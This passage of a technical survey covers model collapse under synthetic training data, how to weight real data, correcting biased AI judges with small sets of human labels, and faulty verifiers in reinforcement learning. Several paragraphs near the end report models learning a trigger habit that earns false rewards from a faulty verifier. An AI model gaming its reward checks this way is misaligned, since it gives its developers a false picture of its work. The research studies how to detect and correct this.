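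Without outside data or other constraints, the model collapses. With outside data, and M large, its parameters θ keep fluctuating, and the long-run probability of each value is proportional to

e^(−2m KL(q‖θ))

where q is the outside distribution and KL(q‖θ) measures its distance from the model with parameters θ. M doesn't appear in the formula, so one outside sample per round can prevent collapse even among thousands of synthetic ones. But preventing collapse is a low standard. For moderately large m, the formula implies fluctuations about as large as the error of a model fitted once to 2m real samples. Adding 50 real samples in every round for ever would therefore give a model about as accurate as one fitted to 100.

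Jangjoo and colleagues also show that a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are likely, can sometimes prevent collapse without outside data. The prior, which may be wrong, then influences where the model settles. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than these models and behave differently.

### Giving real data more weight

A developer who knows which data are real can count them more heavily. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, derive the best weight for a developer who collects n new real samples each round, generates m synthetic ones from the previous model and discards everything older. To estimate a mean, the developer gives the real average a weight of w and the synthetic average 1 − w. For data with a variance of 1, the long-run squared error V must satisfy

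V = w²/n + (1 − w)²(V + 1/m)

The first term comes from the new real samples. The second combines the previous model's error with the noise from sampling it. Writing k for n/m and minimising V gives

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2

and a squared error of w/n. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The table compares this rule with pooling, which counts every sample equally. Errors are relative to training only on the current round's real data.

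| Real : synthetic | Real weight, pooled | Best real weight | Error, pooled | Error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 62% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 27% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 1 : 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Weighting hardly matters when most of the data is real, but it cuts the error to about a fifth when synthetic samples outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. The same weighting rule is asymptotically optimal for estimating variances and for a wide class of regression models.

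Synthetic data helps here because the previous model learned from real data that the developer no longer has. He, Xu and Cheng mention privacy law as one reason for discarding old data, since California lets users ask platforms to keep their personal information only for a limited time. With a fixed weight, the error never falls below w/n. A developer who kept all the real data would do better, because the error would keep falling as the data accumulated.

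Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, quantify how much it helps to know whether each sample is real or model-generated. They consider a developer who keeps all past data and estimates how often each of a fixed set of items occurs. In most cases, and up to constant factors, n mixed samples with a real share of ρ are as useful as nρ real samples if the developer knows which are real, and nρ² if not. A million samples, 10% of them real, would then be as useful as 100,000 real samples in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

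A watermark, a hidden pattern that marks a model's outputs, can supply part of this information. Suppose 1% of the data is real and a detector mislabels 10% of both real and synthetic samples. By Kanabar and Gastpar's formula, the detector makes the data worth 7.5 times as many real samples as it would be without labels, whereas perfect labels would make it worth 100 times as many. Real samples are so rare that they make up only about 8% of those the detector labels as real. With a 1% error rate, the factor would be about 50. As real data becomes rarer, a detector must mislabel a smaller share of synthetic samples as real to remain useful.

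### When a small synthetic share does lasting harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In their linear regression, the synthetic labels come from a source with the wrong coefficients. When there are many more examples than coefficients,

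test error ≈ σ²d/n + (1 − ρ)²c²

where d is the number of coefficients, n the number of examples, σ² the noise in the labels and c² the average squared gap between the synthetic source and the truth. More data reduces the first term but not the second.

The second term can be very small. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of 0.0001, which equals the ordinary random error only at 10,000 examples per coefficient. A 10% share adds 0.01, which equals the random error at about 100 examples per coefficient. The theorem therefore rules out unlimited improvement, but a developer with less data might never notice the effect.

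Turgeman and Tirer find no such limit because their synthetic data comes from the current model, which improves as real data arrives. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the error in the synthetic source stays the same however much data the developer collects. This difference also explains the conflicting advice on how to weight synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues find that its best weight goes to zero as the dataset grows, because a fixed error eventually outweighs any reduction in noise.

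Ordinary training can also fail when synthetic labels come from the latest model. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of the labels collected so far. Each round adds n new examples. The true rule labels a share ρ of them, the previous model labels the rest, and the learner can't tell which is which.

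Suppose one kind of example makes up 1/n of the data. For large n, there is about a 37% chance that it is missing from the first round, so the model has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, every synthetic label for that kind of example will also be wrong until the real labels outnumber them. If the share of real labels, ρ, is less than half, that may never happen. The chance that wrong labels outnumber real ones from the very first label onwards is 1 − 2ρ, or 20% when 40% of the labels are real.

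Amin, Bie and colleagues prove that an ordinary average still converges to the true mean under the same contamination. Every real sample moves an average a little, but a classifier that follows the majority label doesn't change until the real labels are in the majority.

Better algorithms can learn the true rule as long as some of the data is real. Because all synthetic labels come from the previous model, any label that contradicts that model's prediction must be real. One algorithm uses these labels to find the model's mistakes. This would be much harder on the web, where many models contribute text and people make mistakes too.

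When data accumulates without new real samples, guarantees against collapse also depend on technical assumptions. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that maximum likelihood can avoid collapse even as the original real data becomes a vanishing share of the total. Their proof assumes standard conditions on the model and a sample size that grows slowly with the number of rounds. They also construct models that violate these conditions and collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though they would learn correctly from real data alone.

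*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability when decoding can also shift the outputs. The required ratio rises steeply as the rarest item gets rarer. If that item makes up 0.1% of human data and the temperature is 1, the condition requires more than two million human samples per synthetic one. This can't be a realistic minimum, because Turgeman and Tirer prove convergence with far less real data in their setting. But it shows how hard it is to guarantee that a model will preserve every rare item.

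### Mixtures in pre-training

Experiments with language models give mixed results. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of simple children's stories and imitations written by another GPT-2 model. Even with a moderate share of imitations, the models improved more slowly as the training data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but for the mixtures they observed only the slowdown. A stronger language model had written the original stories, so the experiment compared text from two models rather than human text with synthetic text.

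*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested larger-scale pre-training and found that the effect of synthetic text depends on its type. Mixing rephrased documents with natural text did not make models worse. Adding textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch led to clearly higher loss on other kinds of text, especially with small training sets. It often did harm even when most of the mixture was natural, so the ratio of real to synthetic data is not enough to determine whether a mixture is safe.

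The difference probably arises because rephrased text takes its subject and facts from a real document. If the documents are a representative sample, rare subjects appear in the rephrased text about as often as they do in real text. When a model writes a textbook from scratch, the content also comes from the model, so its gaps and biases affect what the textbook covers as well as how it is worded.

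These experiments cover only one round of training on synthetic data, so they don't show what happens when the resulting models generate the next training corpus. They also don't rule out the small permanent error that Dohmatob and colleagues predict, which might become visible only with more data. Developers such as the K2 Team pre-train on a great deal of synthetic text, but the quality of the finished models doesn't show how well they would have done with the same amount of new human text instead.

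### What makes real data a reliable anchor

Real data works as an anchor only if the developer knows where it came from. Text from before ChatGPT's release is a relatively safe source, and developers have large archives of it, but it doesn't cover later events, laws or software. A publication date doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote a newer page, and most pages don't have a date. *Language Generation with Replay* lists developers' usual responses as data cleaning, watermarking, policies on synthetic data and ignoring the problem.

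If Pew's figure of 35% synthetic for recent pages is typical, about 65% of new pages are real. By Kanabar and Gastpar's rule, 100 new pages are then worth about 42 real pages without labels showing which are real, and 65 with them. Labels would thus be only moderately useful today. If the real share fell to 10%, the same number of pages would be worth ten times as much with labels as without. Turgeman and Tirer similarly find that removing synthetic samples brings a limited gain while most new data is real, but that the gain keeps growing with the dataset once most of it is synthetic.

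If a detector misclassifies some kinds of human writing as model output, though, removing the pages it flags makes the remaining real data less representative.

The real data must also include enough rare cases. If a type of example makes up 0.1% of the data, a developer needs about 4,600 random real samples for a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Collecting 1,000 takes about a million samples, unless the developer can search for them directly or pay specialists to write them. Targeted collection can also offset a known bias in the filter. In the rare-question example, raising the share of rare questions in the real half from 10% to 16% would keep their share of the whole mixture at 10%. The developer would need to know that those questions are disappearing and what their correct share is.

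Finally, the judge that filters the synthetic data should not also filter the real data. Suppose all the real answers in the example are correct, but the developer passes them through the same verifier, which accepts 95% of the answers to common questions and 50% of the answers to rare ones. The share of rare questions in the real half falls to 5.5%, and their share in the mixture settles at 3.4% instead of 6.2%, even though half the mixture is still real. The same problem arises if a developer uses one quality model to filter both web pages and synthetic text.

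Human selection is independent of the judge but can have its own biases. Ferbach and colleagues point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of generated images with human ratings. According to its documentation, the raters were mostly from Western, educated, rich countries. A developer who needs to represent other users would have to collect data from them directly.

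## Using a small set of real labels to measure and correct bias

Anchoring a model takes a lot of real training data, but a developer can estimate how far off a judge's verdicts are on average with only a few hundred real labels. A real label is a verdict on one output, given by a source the developer trusts more than the judge, such as an expert or an exact check. The developer needs an outside source like this because synthetic data can pass a comparison with the data it came from even if it is poor.

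*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) shows this for tables of records in which one class is rare, such as patients with an unusual complication. Developers often add synthetic members of the rare class with SMOTE, which places each new point between two real members, or with one of its many variants. The standard check finds each synthetic point's nearest neighbour in the real data and counts the point as valid if that neighbour belongs to the rare class. But the real data still includes the two rare-class points that SMOTE started from, and one of them is often the nearest neighbour, so the check is biased towards counting synthetic points as valid. More data doesn't remove this bias, because the distances to the two starting points and to other real points shrink at the same rate.

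This can be fixed by splitting each class at random, running the generator on one half and looking for the synthetic points' neighbours in the other. To test this, Hassanat and colleagues took four datasets, hid most of the real rare-class records and scored synthetic points against the hidden records. Over 1,040 combinations of method and class ratio, the standard check's estimate of the share of invalid points was off by an average of 13 to 59 percentage points, depending on the dataset, compared with 4 or 5 for the split test. The standard check underestimated the share in 96% to 99% of cases. On three sets of medical records, 30, 14 and 19 of 91 methods passed the standard check, but none passed the split test.

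A point fails as "invalid" here if the common class dominates its surroundings, so even a real rare-class record can fail. For example, if the rare class makes up 5% of the data, a region containing 10% of the rare class and only 2% of the common class still has almost four common records for every rare one. When Hassanat and colleagues put real rare-class records through the split test, 18% to 84% of them failed, about the same as for the best generators. A poor result can therefore come from overlap between the classes rather than a fault in the generator.

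They also prove more generally that, in the worst case, no calculation using only the training sample and the synthetic points can detect invalid points, because two populations may differ only in a region the sample missed.

### Correcting a judge's average

Real labels can correct a judge's average even if nobody knows why the judge is wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number N of cheap predictions with a small number n of trusted labels. For a judge, the calculation is

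estimate = judge's average on N outputs + average of (human − judge) on n labelled outputs

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes it less precise. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √( Var(human − judge)/n + Var(judge)/N )

Suppose a judge passes 84% of 10,000 outputs, and people label another 400 from the same source. Of the 400, the judge wrongly passes 32 (8%) and wrongly fails 8 (2%). Its average is therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected pass rate is 78%. The difference between human and judge has a variance of 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964, so the margin of error is

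1.96 √( 0.0964/400 + 0.1344/10,000 ) ≈ 3.1 points

If people pass 78% of the 400 outputs, the labels alone give a margin of 4.1 points, and it would take about 670 labels to reduce that to 3.1. The judge's uncorrected 84% would have a margin of only 0.7 points, which makes a wrong figure look very precise. Judging a million outputs instead of 10,000 would only reduce the corrected estimate's margin to 3.0 points.

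With a poor judge, this method can be worse than ignoring the judge. In the earlier filtering example, the verifier accepts only 32% of answers to rare questions although 60% are correct. It wrongly rejects 30% of all these answers and wrongly accepts 2%. With 1,000 judged answers and 40 labels, the corrected estimate has a margin of 15.5 points, compared with 15.2 for the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

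estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on N outputs − judge's average on n labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the labels. The best value here is about 0.48, which cuts the margin to 13.5 points, still too wide to be of much use. A developer who cares about rare questions would do better to draw 200 of the 400 labels from them, which gives a margin of about 6 points.

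The original method also assumes that the judge was not trained on the labelled outputs. A judge trained on those labels will look more accurate on them than it really is. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this problem with a method similar to cross-validation. The developer divides the labels into parts, trains a judge on all but one part, measures its bias on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Zrnic and Candès find this more precise than setting aside some of the labels for training.

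### A limit on the saving

How much a judge can help depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the true ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This holds for pass-or-fail scores, labels drawn at random, and any unbiased estimate that treats the judge as a black box. In the example with 400 labels, ρ² is 0.48, so even unlimited judged outputs could not make the estimate more precise than one from about 760 labels alone.

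They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, a judge can at most double the effective number of labels. This condition will often hold for developers of the strongest models, because their model may well be better at the task than any available judge.

Two is the upper limit, and the real gain can be far smaller. Suppose a model succeeds 92% of the time and a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, with its errors split evenly between false passes and false failures. Then ρ² is only 0.10, and 400 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are at most as precise as about 446 labels alone. Even a judge with high agreement can provide no gain. If a model succeeds 95% of the time and a judge passes a random 95% of its outputs, the judge agrees with the truth on 90.5%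 of outputs and its average is exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are good.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gain stayed below a factor of two unless leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. In some cases, using GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers had nearly the same effect as doubling the number of real labels. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply where checking is much easier than answering, as in the Countdown puzzles.

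Dorner and colleagues also explain why a correction measured on one model can't be reused for another. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80% of which are right. Models A and B both get all of those questions right, and A also gets another 5% of the questions right, while B gets another 10%. The judge marks a model wrong only on questions that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong. It therefore gives A 95%, when its true score is 85%, and gives B 90%, which is correct.

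### Reporting results from a judge

Another way to correct a pass rate is to use the judge's error rates:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false-positive rate) / J

In the example, the judge wrongly passes 32 of 88 bad outputs, a false-positive rate of 36%, and J is 0.61. The formula again gives 78%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, and its extended version allows for a judge that is more reliable on some kinds of output than on others. A judge's error rates often differ between the models it evaluates, so a developer can't assume that rates measured on one model apply to another. Zhou and colleagues' verifier, for example, caught far fewer of a stronger model's mistakes.

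Some developers correct for a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers, without checking whether it is actually a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this can backfire. On a set of news summaries with human ratings, length had a 0.79 correlation with the human score, and adjusting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The adjustment did help on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality. A developer needs human labels to tell the two cases apart.

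Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report a verifier's version and settings as well as its error rates. In one audit they cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all of which were equivalent to the reference. They also ask researchers to separately name the grader used for the final results, since a training method can score differently under different graders.

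### Correcting the reward during training

Measured error rates can also correct rewards. If the verifier's errors are random, replacing each reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J

makes it right on average. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, an accepted answer gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0. Single rewards become noisier as J shrinks. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

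A second method needs only the false-negative rate f. It gives accepted answers a weight of f and rejected ones −(1 − f). Correct answers then average zero and wrong ones average −J, so training still favours correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a version that estimates f during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. When researchers made a checker reject answers in certain formats, this version raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the ordinary reward.

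These methods have little to correct, because random errors mainly weaken the learning signal. Egashira and colleagues regard one such correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

Corrections based on average error rates fail when the label errors match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang gave the second method the true error rates and trained on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong labels taken from the model's own answers. The method did about as well as uncorrected GRPO, and every method they tried scored 3 to 7 points below GRPO trained on clean labels.

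Suppose a question is mislabelled, and the model gives the labelled answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers the rest. The verifier rejects every right answer and accepts 57% of the wrong ones, so J for this question is −0.57. Averaged over all questions, J may still be positive. A correction based on that average is the same for every question, so the reward on this one still favours wrong answers over right ones. To fix this, the developer would have to know which questions are mislabelled, and could then correct the labels themselves.

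### Correct verdicts at intervals

A developer who can use a correct verifier only some of the time might alternate it with a faulty one. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments. Where the faulty verifier alone had caused a plateau, using the correct one every 10 steps turned the plateau into a delay. Where the word "python" had caused a collapse, using the correct verifier every 10 steps slowed the collapse only a little, and preventing it required using the correct verifier every 2 steps.

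With 256 answers per step and 500 steps, these schedules need 12,800 and 64,000 correct verdicts. Software can provide that many for arithmetic problems at almost no cost, but most developers could not collect that many from people.

The occasional training steps with the correct verifier usually didn't remove the habit that triggered false rewards. Instead, the models learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Once every answer contains the trigger, the model learns only from the steps with the correct verifier. The faulty verifier is then harmless as long as the correct one stays in use, but the developer is paying for many steps that do nothing.

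### Labels for the most misleading problems

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether true labels for only some problems could stabilise training on a model's own majority votes. They trained on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, using true labels for 20% of the problems and majority votes for the rest. Training still collapsed, whether they chose the 20% at random or chose the problems on which the model's answers varied most.

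They argue that a label is worth most where it would change the update most. For each problem, they compare the list A of normalised rewards under the true label with the list Ã under the majority vote, and calculate the distance between them:

gap = ‖A − Ã‖

The gap is zero if the vote is right. If five of eight attempts share a wrong answer, two are right and one is wrong in another way, the gap is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight is right, the gap is only 2.8, because a true label would then give every attempt the same reward and the model would learn nothing from it. The best problems to label are therefore those where some attempts are right but a wrong answer gets more votes.

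The gap can't be calculated without the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activations and the spread of its answers. Their method, CARE, keeps the votes that look most reliable (10% or 25% of problems, depending on the model), gets true labels for the 20% with the largest predicted gap and discards the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

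| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest actual gap, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

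Wang and colleagues compare methods by the best checkpoint of each run, so the collapses are worse than the table suggests.

Targeting only partly explains CARE's success. Labelling the problems with the largest actual gap largely prevented the collapse, but for the smallest model it did no better than votes alone. CARE also discards more than half of the problems, most of which have doubtful votes. Training on the random 20% alone worked better than adding votes for the other 80%. A developer with a small budget for labels would therefore gain something just by dropping the unverified problems.

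Other outside checks can replace real labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if it has a computer-checked proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with true labels.

### Choosing and renewing the labels

Labels that are useful for training can give a wrong estimate of a judge's bias. If a developer labels the outputs on which the judge looks least reliable, the bias measured on them will not be the judge's average bias across all outputs. The simplest solution is to keep a separate random sample for measurement. Otherwise the developer must know each output's chance of selection and weight it by the inverse of that chance. If people label every suspicious output and a random tenth of the rest, each labelled output from the rest has to count ten times.

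The random sample should come from the current model's outputs before any filtering, because a sample of accepted outputs can reveal false positives but no false negatives. The sample also goes out of date as the model changes. Suppose an update raises the true pass rate in the main example from 78% to 85%, but the new model's mistakes are harder to spot, and the judge now wrongly passes 12% of all outputs while still wrongly failing 2%. The judge's pass rate rises to 95%. With the old 6-point correction, the developer would report 89%, a gain of 11 points when the real gain is 7. The judge's errors can grow quickly during reinforcement learning. In one of Egashira and colleagues' runs, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps.

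As in an end-to-end test, the developer must also keep these labels out of training and out of any choice between models. If the developer uses them to choose among 20 equally good versions of a model, and the estimates have independent errors with a margin of 3.1 points each, the version that looks best will on average appear about 3 points better than it is.

All these methods correct the judge towards human labels, which can be biased too. If annotators wrongly approve 5% of outputs because they look convincing, the corrected rate will be 5 points too high, whether there are 400 labels or 40,000. Human labels can be much worse. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372. An outside group had already corrected 161 of the 498 questions in one of the dataset's test sets. Zhu and Kang had one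 person propose each correction and another check it independently, and repeated this until the check passed. A second reader catches slips and individual misreadings, but not mistakes that both readers would make.
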